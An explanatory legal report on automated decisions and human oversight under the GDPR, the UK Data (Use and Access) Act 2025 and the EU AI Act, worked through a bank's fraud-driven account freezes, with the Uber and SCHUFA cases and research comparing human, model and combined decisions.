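The third question is whether the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an agency refuses a visa or a housing benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the ICO says that freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can qualify. A freeze might cause one customer to miss the rent but barely affect another who has a second account. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can confidently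 tell these people apart. The bank probably can't, since it doesn't see its customers' accounts elsewhere.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the bank needs one of three exceptions. One covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The bank could argue that its contract includes keeping customers' money safe, and that a thief can empty an account before an analyst opens the case. But EU regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so the argument fails if a less intrusive method would work as well. For example, the bank might be able to hold only the suspicious payment until an analyst reviews it, and leave the rest of the account open.

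Another exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law contains suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists preventing fraud and tax evasion as one purpose for such laws. But a law that requires banks to watch for suspicious payments doesn't necessarily allow them to freeze accounts without a human decision, so a bank would have to find a provision that does.

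The remaining exception is explicit consent. The customer must also give it freely, so a clause in the account's standard terms is unlikely to be enough. Consent would be a much better basis if the bank offered an opt-out like the one described earlier.

All three exceptions become narrower if the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade union membership. The bank would then need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Payment records can reveal such data through union dues or a donation to a mosque, so the bank has to know which payments its model uses.

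Finally, if the bank relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the freeze. If it relies on a law, that law must provide safeguards for the customer. The EU AI Act may impose further duties, including human oversight of high-risk AI systems under Article 14.

### When a score is the decision

In case C-634/21, SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that Article 22 did not apply to its scoring because it only informed its business customers, who made the decisions. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

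The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

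The Court did not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on the score strongly, but this is much less certain for a lender that refuses 60% of such applicants after looking at their income and savings. The Court also left the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

Suppose an outside bureau calculated fraud scores and sold them to many banks. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the bureau would itself be making automated decisions wherever the banks drew strongly on its scores, even if it had never frozen an account. At the bank whose analysts approve nearly everything the model proposes, the model's scores determine the outcome about as reliably as SCHUFA's did, so a court could well treat the score as the decision even though an analyst signs each freeze.

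### The Uber fine

The second-largest fine yet under the GDPR went to Uber, for decisions much like the bank's. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples such as taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. The Dutch data protection authority found that the software also deactivated drivers temporarily for low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low.

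The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took them to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

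The third decision, dated 17 August 2026, concerned conduct between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had made solely automated decisions with significant effects and had not told drivers enough about them. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). On 21 August, the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. Rijo calculates that this was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The maximum is 4%.

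Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate the suspended accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings. Uber said its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). The Dutch authority accepts that the violations have stopped.

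Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, saying that 126 in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. This figure covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers the software cut off between 2018 and 2022. A small number might justify a smaller fine, but it would not make the decisions lawful, because Article 22 protects each person individually.

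Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Suspending first and reviewing later

Many companies act on a fraud alert immediately and have someone check it afterwards. The Dutch authority treated Uber's temporary suspensions as decisions in their own right, not just as precautions before a later review. According to the CNIL's summary, they were automated decisions because no human took part in them, and they significantly affected drivers, who couldn't earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

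Human review has two legal functions in UK law, as Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, explains. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also carry it out to comply with data protection law. The same distinction applies under Article 22. If an analyst properly reviews a case before the bank freezes the account, the freeze is not solely automated. If the analyst reviews the case an hour after the freeze, the freeze was solely automated. The bank then needs a valid exception and also owes the customer the review as a safeguard.

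A temporary block may still be lawful after the Uber decision if it is too short or too minor to have a significant effect, or if an exception applies. A court could also overturn the decision on appeal. Until then, a company that defends its suspensions as "usually brief" is using an argument the regulator has already rejected. It would do better to measure how long its suspensions last, including the longest ones, and find out what people lose while suspended.

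### The United Kingdom's more permissive rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. The first three questions are nearly the same as in the EU, but an organisation no longer needs an exception for most decisions. It must tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

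Two restrictions remain on significant decisions made solely by automated means. An organisation that uses especially sensitive data for such a decision needs explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. And no organisation can base such a decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of approved purposes for which organisations don't have to weigh their interests against the individual's. Preventing crime is on the list, so a British bank could easily breach this restriction by mistake. The bank may use an automatic freeze to prevent fraud, but it needs a different legal basis for using the data, such as an ordinary legitimate interest, which does require that weighing.

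The Act comes close to letting police and other law enforcement bodies suspend first and review later. They can withhold the safeguards when this is necessary for purposes such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A private bank can't use this provision for its own fraud checks.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, but it doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful. It only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. In its draft guidance, the ICO sets out criteria for the person involved, who should:

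- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Suppose an analyst carefully checks 20 of the 200 accounts that the model flags each working day, before any freeze. No human is involved in the other 180 cases, which add up to 45,000 of the 50,000 flags over a year of 250 working days. The bank can still use spot checks to see how often its model is wrong, but they don't change the legal status of the decisions nobody checked.

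The ICO wants human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision. A manager who reviews lateness records from a clocking-in system before deciding whether to warn an employee counts as involved, but someone who only designs the system or types in the data does not. Organisations should also record how the person was involved.

The ICO last updated this guidance on 31 March 2026, and it was still marked as a draft in June. The criteria are good evidence of how the regulator would approach a case, but they could change, and they don't bind a court. Ministers could also pre-empt them by making regulations under Article 22D that declare particular cases to have meaningful human involvement or to lack it. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

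Organisations may also misclassify their own decisions. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. These employers did not realise this or understand the safeguards they owed applicants. Evidence from 30 employers can't show how common the problem is across the country, but an employer that believes a human is deciding has no reason to tell applicants how to get a human involved.

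Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which considers a human's "mere presence" insufficient, also wants the reviewer, in Crick's account, to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. This standard is harder to meet than the ICO's criteria. An analyst could have the training and authority to reject a freeze, and could read the whole file, but still find everything in it suspicious because they saw the model's score first.

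The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, also describes the wider legal landscape as "patchy and confused". The committee objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator, but these recommendations did not change what an organisation must do under Articles 22A to 22D.

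### When an official follows a recommendation

Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the UK safeguards even if an AI system heavily influenced it. A benefits official who reads a claimant's file and then follows the system's recommendation may owe the claimant none of the four safeguards. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty in public law can partly fill this gap. (This is a different Huq from the Chicago law professor discussed above.)

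The duty to inquire comes from a dispute over schools in the 1970s. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

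Lord Diplock reviewed the order in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. He asked whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not informed himself adequately, because he had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

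An official who accepts an AI recommendation may know little about the system that produced it. If a benefits agency stops a claimant's payments because a model gave them a high fraud score, the official may know everything in the claimant's file but not how often the model is wrong or whether anyone tested it on people like this claimant. Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should include whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much an official must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

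A claimant would find this duty hard to enforce. Judges mostly let the authority choose what inquiries to make. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because another inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an official relies substantially on a system, facts about its reliability become central to a rational decision.

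Huq's argument makes sense, since an official can't rationally give weight to a score without some idea of how good it is. But it is an argument about how judges should apply the duty, so public bodies can't be sure how far the duty goes. In a speech, Lord Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, predicted that judicial review of automated decisions would probably fill gaps between regulatory regimes in countries without a comprehensive AI law (Sales, 2025). The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good those inputs are. None of this binds a private bank, because the duty applies to public authorities.

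### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The EU may also relax its rules. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The three exceptions would remain, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

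The change would help the bank a great deal. At present, a regulator can argue that automatic freezes are unnecessary because seven analysts could handle all 200 daily flags. That argument would be much weaker under the Commission's wording, though the bank would still have to show that the freeze itself was necessary for its contract with the customer.

In their February 2026 response, EU data protection regulators asked lawmakers to clarify the changes to the rules on automated decisions so that they would be "meaningful and legally sound", according to the European Data Protection Board's *Digital Omnibus*. This was a fairly mild objection, listed among the points that needed fine-tuning. The regulators' strongest criticism was of a proposed change to the definition of personal data.

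The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position reportedly deletes the Commission's proposed change to Article 22 and would keep the current wording. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council was due to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The amendment could return in those talks, but for now the bank has to comply with Article 22 as it stands.

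### The bank's account freeze

The bank's main options would probably fare as follows under the two sets of rules.

| Arrangement | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model freezes accounts and nobody reviews them | Prohibited unless an exception applies, and unlawful even then without a route to a human | Unlawful without a route to a human |
| The model freezes an account for two hours, and an analyst decides whether to extend the freeze | The first two hours need an exception if their effect is significant; a properly reviewed extension does not | The first two hours need safeguards if their effect is significant; a properly reviewed extension does not |
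| Analysts approve nearly every freeze within seconds | Probably still solely automated, so the bank needs an exception | Probably still solely automated, so the bank needs safeguards |
| The model holds one payment, and an analyst reviews the case before any freeze | The freeze is outside Article 22; the hold is too, unless delaying that payment has a significant effect | The freeze needs no Article 22C safeguards; the hold needs them only if its effect is significant |

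The two-hour freeze is the hardest to classify. For most customers, losing access to an account for two hours is much less serious than losing a source of income. But some freezes will block a rent payment or leave someone unable to pay for a train home, and the bank can't reliably identify those customers in advance. In the EU, the bank would be safer assuming that the effect is significant and looking for an exception.

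The contract exception is the most plausible, and the bank would need evidence to rely on it. It could measure how quickly thieves move money after the first suspicious payment. If they typically empty an account within ten minutes through several small transfers, holding a single payment won't stop them, and an analyst who needs 15 minutes will be too late. The bank would then have a reasonable case that an immediate, temporary freeze is necessary. If most thefts consist of one large transfer, holding that transfer would protect the customer just as well, and the bank would have trouble justifying a freeze on the whole account.

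## Duties attached to high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act attaches duties to high-risk AI systems, a legal class that covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A system's purpose puts it in this class, and human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Human oversight is instead one of the duties. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a bank can avoid the restriction on automated decisions by having an analyst properly review each case first.

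Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the first will apply from 2 December 2027.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One is through product safety law, which applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU laws require an outside body to check before sale. Some medical devices fall into this group.

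The other way is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, are fairly specific, so being used in one of these areas doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The listed uses include filtering job applications, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, evaluating people's creditworthiness and helping officials examine asylum claims. The list also covers pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

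Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This matters most for general-purpose systems, which can do many of the listed tasks. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a chatbot's purpose if the firm presents it as suitable for a broad range of work and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Banning them in the terms of service wouldn't change this if the firm's advertising showed a recruiter using the chatbot to rank applicants.

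A deployer can also become a provider. If a company buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions and then repurposes it to rank job applicants, the company takes on the provider's duties, which it may struggle to meet because it didn't build the chatbot. The original provider normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one.

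The guidelines indicate how regulators will classify systems, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission was supposed to issue them by 2 February 2026 but didn't publish a draft until 19 May. In its commentary *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act.

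### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
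- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions a benefits official will need.

The Commission interprets all four narrowly. A system that scores or ranks applications does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for a decision. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a hiring tool into modules that each look harmless. If the modules' combined output materially influences the decision, the draft treats them as one system. The draft applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

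A person's role can help exempt a system from high-risk status, but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The draft does not separately discuss reviewers who cannot overturn the output, but their involvement can hardly support an exemption. A hiring tool that ranks candidates remains high-risk even if a manager can reject every ranking, so it also remains high-risk if the manager can only approve them.

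A system that profiles people loses the exemption even if it meets one of the four conditions. The draft gives the example of a system that checks whether hiring decisions depart from a company's past practice. That might qualify as detecting patterns, but if the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and loses the exemption.

This rule probably matters more than the four conditions, since most uses in Annex III involve evaluating someone. As a result, the exemption mainly covers software that handles documents or checks finished work.

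Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, where buyers can look it up. Authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But no authority has to approve the exemption in advance, so a mistaken exemption may last until somebody complains or investigates.

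### What people overseeing the system must be able to do

Suppose the bank also buys a model that scores loan applicants. Credit scoring is on the list, so the software firm must design the model to let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives five abilities that the design must support, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The people overseeing the model must be able to understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. For example, a loan officer might need to know that the model's scores are less reliable for freelancers because the firm trained it mostly on data from salaried workers. Someone must also be able to notice if the model starts rejecting twice as many applicants as it did the month before.

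The people overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should prompt doubt. This is the weakest of the five requirements. A loan officer can know about automation bias and still accept every score, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require the provider to show that people using the system catch its errors.

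Officers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean that the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying the loan, or that the applicant looks safer than 70% of other applicants. If only 10% of all applicants default, an applicant with the second kind of score could have well over a 90% chance of repaying. An officer who misread that score as a 70% chance of repaying would turn away a good customer.

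People must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the model at all, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, an officer who learns that an applicant has just started a permanent job could disregard the score and assess the application from scratch.

Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state using a "stop" button or similar procedure. For the loan model, a safe state might mean sending new applications to staff. If the software instead refused every application while the model was off, stopping it would harm applicants.

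None of the five abilities creates a general requirement for a human in the loop. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a bank might satisfy Article 14 with staff who watch automatic loan decisions and can reverse them. The GDPR could still prohibit this arrangement, because nobody would be meaningfully involved before each decision took effect.

### The two-person rule

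Article 14 requires people to check each case when a system identifies someone remotely from their face, gait or other biometric data. Such a system matches a person against a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the phone only checks that you are who you claim to be.

Before a deployer acts on a remote identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

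Suppose a stadium's system wrongly matches 100 visitors with people on a list of banned fans, and a trained guard would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches. One guard would let 10 mistakes through. Two guards whose errors were independent would let through only one (10% of 10%). But such errors often aren't independent. If a visitor really looks like a banned fan, both guards may well be fooled, so the second adds little. The requirement to verify separately prevents one guard from copying the other, but both can still make the same mistake.

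EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule on the ground that it is disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or refusal of entry, so the exemption removes the second check for some of the people who need it most. Even then, police who use remote biometric identification on recorded footage may not rely solely on the system's output to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

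### What the provider builds and the deployer does

Article 14 covers the kind of system the provider must supply. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. Under these articles, the loan model's provider and deployer would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Task | The software firm (provider) | The bank (deployer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
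| Understanding the scores | Makes the model's limits and outputs understandable | Assigns overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Overriding a score | Builds in a way to disregard or reverse it | Gives overseers the authority and support to do so |
| Stopping the model | Provides a procedure that leads to a safe state | Suspends use if it has reason to think the model presents a risk, and informs the firm and the authorities |
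| Data | Uses training and test data that meet the Act's quality criteria | Ensures that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Records | Supplies a system that generates logs | Keeps the logs under its control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months |
| Telling applicants | Supplies the information the bank needs to use the model properly | Informs them that it uses the model to decide on their loans or help decide |

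The firm can build an override button into the system, but it can't ensure that the bank's staff have time to use it. If two loan officers each worked 7.5 hours a day and had to check 600 applications between them, they would have 90 seconds for each one. Article 26 doesn't set a minimum time or staffing level, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An authority could still argue that these officers lack the "necessary support" the article requires.

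Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU database but isn't. Some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights under Article 27, and people affected by certain decisions can request an explanation under Article 86. Banks can meet the duty to monitor the system by complying with the governance rules they already follow under financial services law.

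The July 2026 amendments weakened a separate duty concerning staff knowledge. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate, but now they need only take measures to support that literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. Under the stricter requirement in Article 26, the people who oversee a high-risk system will still need to be competent.

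Breaches of the provider's obligations or of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The July amendments extended to "small mid-cap" companies a rule that limits fines to the lower of the two amounts. These companies have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Such a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

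### The delay and the missing standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. Many member states were late setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act needs, and the technical standards were also late. Standards turn general duties into specifications that engineers can follow. If a provider follows the official standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without those standards, each provider must decide for itself, for example, how quickly a stop procedure must act or how to test whether a loan officer understands a score, and may learn years later that a regulator disagrees.

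The regulation does not give a firm date for the missing standards. The Commission should ensure that supporting measures are ready "in due time", and it must ask the European standards bodies to develop further standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product safety laws. Providers could therefore still be without the standards they need in late 2027. However, the legal duties no longer depend on the standards being ready, and will apply from the new fixed dates even if the standards bodies have not finished.

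One argument against the delay is that it leaves people without the Act's protection for another 16 months while companies continue to screen job applicants and score borrowers. A less obvious objection is that it gives systems first sold during those months an exemption that may never expire. The Act's high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, for example, can keep selling identical copies in 2028 and later without meeting the duties. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

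This is hard to reconcile with the EU's stated aim of easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection". The grace period also rewards companies for releasing systems early and then leaving the design alone, even when a redesign would make the systems safer. How much this matters will depend on what regulators consider a significant change. Companies that frequently retrain or replace their models may soon lose the exemption.

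The case for delay is also much stronger for providers than for deployers. A software firm has good reason to want a technical standard before it designs and documents a product for the whole EU market, but a bank doesn't need one to appoint a competent loan officer, give that officer authority to reject a score, or tell applicants that it uses a model. The EU could have started deployers' duties earlier, although deployers would then have had to work with whatever instructions their providers supplied.

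### Rules outside the EU

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making resemble the GDPR in that they do not cover decisions with enough human involvement. South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the EU AI Act because its duties depend on the field in which a system is used. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies only to federal agencies and requires people to make some decisions.

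| Rules | Trigger | Human role | Right to opt out or appeal | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision, such as one on lending, housing or work | None required, but the rules don't apply if a person understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision | Opt-out, with exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision | Duties from 1 January 2027 |
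| Canada | A federal agency uses an automated system to make an administrative decision or help make it | A person makes the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | No general opt-out; agencies must tell people how to challenge a decision | Compliance since April 2020 |
| South Korea | "High-impact" AI in listed fields, such as healthcare, hiring and loan screening | Businesses must arrange human management and supervision | No general opt-out in this act | In force since 22 January 2026 |

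Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its effective date the following year. Summaries of the original act may be out of date, so companies there should check the current text.

California comes closest to letting affected people choose whether a human or an automated system decides. But a business that offers a proper appeal can often refuse to let customers opt out of automation, so a human may consider their case only after the system has decided against them. Canada's approach gives people less choice but more certainty, because they don't have to request a human decision at the higher impact levels. That certainty depends heavily on the agency assessing the impact correctly, since an agency that rates a system too low can automate the decision entirely.

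### The bank's fraud model

The model that freezes accounts probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. The closest entry in Annex III covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness or establish a credit score, but it exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this exception applies if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. The entry may not apply anyway, because freezing an account doesn't involve judging whether a customer will repay a loan.

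Using the model to detect money laundering wouldn't change this, unless the bank also linked it to credit assessment. The bank wouldn't fall under the law enforcement entries either. In the Commission's example, an accounting firm that detects money laundering to meet its own legal obligations acts on its own behalf, not on behalf of the police.

Automatically freezing a bank account can be serious enough for the GDPR to restrict it, but the AI Act attaches none of its high-risk duties to the model that triggers the freeze. The software firm doesn't have to build in a stop procedure, and the bank doesn't have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26. This is a gap, since losing access to an account can harm someone as much as being refused a loan.

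The gap looks odder when compared with the Uber case. Annex III's entry on work covers systems that monitor the behaviour of people in work-related relationships or make decisions about ending those relationships, and it has no exception for fraud. Software that suspends drivers for suspected fraud would therefore plausibly be high-risk, while similar software that freezes a driver's bank account would not be.

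If the bank adapted its fraud model to predict which customers would repay an overdraft, it would be using AI to evaluate creditworthiness and would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The draft is less clear about a bank that leaves the model unchanged but lets loan officers see its fraud scores. The draft says that a system intended for fraud detection stays outside the entry even if its output "may be used for the creditworthiness assessment". A bank could exploit this by letting fraud scores decide loan applications, although a regulator might well argue that the scores' main purpose had changed.

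The bank still has a practical reason to ask its software firm for most of what Article 14 requires. An analyst's review is unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement under the GDPR if nobody at the bank can interpret the model's score or the software gives the analyst no way to reject a freeze.

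## Comparing human, machine and joint decisions

The law may require a bank to have an analyst review each account freeze, or to use a model that staff can override. Meeting either requirement does not show that review improves decisions, because reviewers can overturn correct outputs as well as wrong ones. The bank can learn whether review helps only by measuring its effect.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare careless use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures people without specifying what the human does. They urge anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it.

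### Three options on the same cases

To get that evidence, the bank has to compare analysts alone, the model alone, and the model with human review. All three must decide the same cases, or cases assigned to them at random. Otherwise, analysts who received only the difficult cases could look worse than the model even if they were better.

Leaving out one option can be misleading. If the bank only compares analysts with and without the model, it will learn whether the model improves the analysts' decisions, but not whether the two together do better than the model alone. Researchers call it augmentation when the combination beats the human alone, and synergy only when it also beats the machine alone.

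Suppose the bank tests all three options on a year's 50,000 flagged accounts, of which 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. (Error rates across the whole bank are higher than in the two districts compared earlier.) Under the review option, the model proposes 8,100 freezes and an analyst checks each one before it takes effect. The analysts don't see the accounts the model leaves alone, so they can't catch the frauds it misses.

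| Option | Missed frauds | Wrongful freezes | All errors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff alone | 1,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 89.0% |
| Model alone | 500 | 3,600 | 4,100 | 91.8% |
| Model with review | 950 | 2,160 | 3,110 | 93.8% |

The reviewers overturn 1,440 of the model's 3,600 wrongful freezes, or 40%, and 450 of its 4,500 correct ones, or 10%. These two rates are much more useful than the overall override rate of 23%, which mixes good overrides with bad ones. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) separates the same two effects for doctors who receive AI advice. Individual doctors corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the advice, and every senior doctor corrected more diagnoses than they changed from right to wrong.

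Review gives the bank its highest accuracy, but accuracy is a poor basis for the choice. A bank that never froze an account would be right about all 45,000 innocent customers and miss every thief. It would still be 90% accurate, which is better than its own staff. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, similarly warns that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. The bank therefore has to count missed frauds and wrongful freezes separately and decide how much each matters.

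### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table is based on the assumption that the bank learns the truth about every flagged account. If money is stolen from an account the bank left open, the customer will usually report it. If the bank freezes the account, no theft happens, and the bank has to work out whether one would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is especially severe in bail decisions, because a judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned to court.

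Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in an influential 2018 study of bail in New York City. They built a model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court and used it to assess whom to release, but for simplicity they left out how bail amounts are set, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the method relied on cases reaching judges at random and on some judges being more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use people released by lenient judges to estimate what similar people jailed by stricter judges would have done if released. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers had to simulate those defendants' results under several assumptions.

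In the simulations, following the model could reduce crime (here mostly failure to appear) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that much of their error came from inconsistency.

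This is good evidence that the judges ranked risks badly. But the gains assume that courts would always follow the model, so we can infer little from them about what happens when a judge can reject its advice. A 2024 reanalysis by Rambachan found a more limited case for automation. It estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing the judges' decisions where those mistakes occurred clearly improved results, but whether replacing every decision did so depended on the weight given to different errors.

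A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a computer calculated a risk score for every arrested person but the judge saw it only in randomly chosen cases. The selective labels problem affects both groups of cases, but it largely cancels out when researchers compare them.

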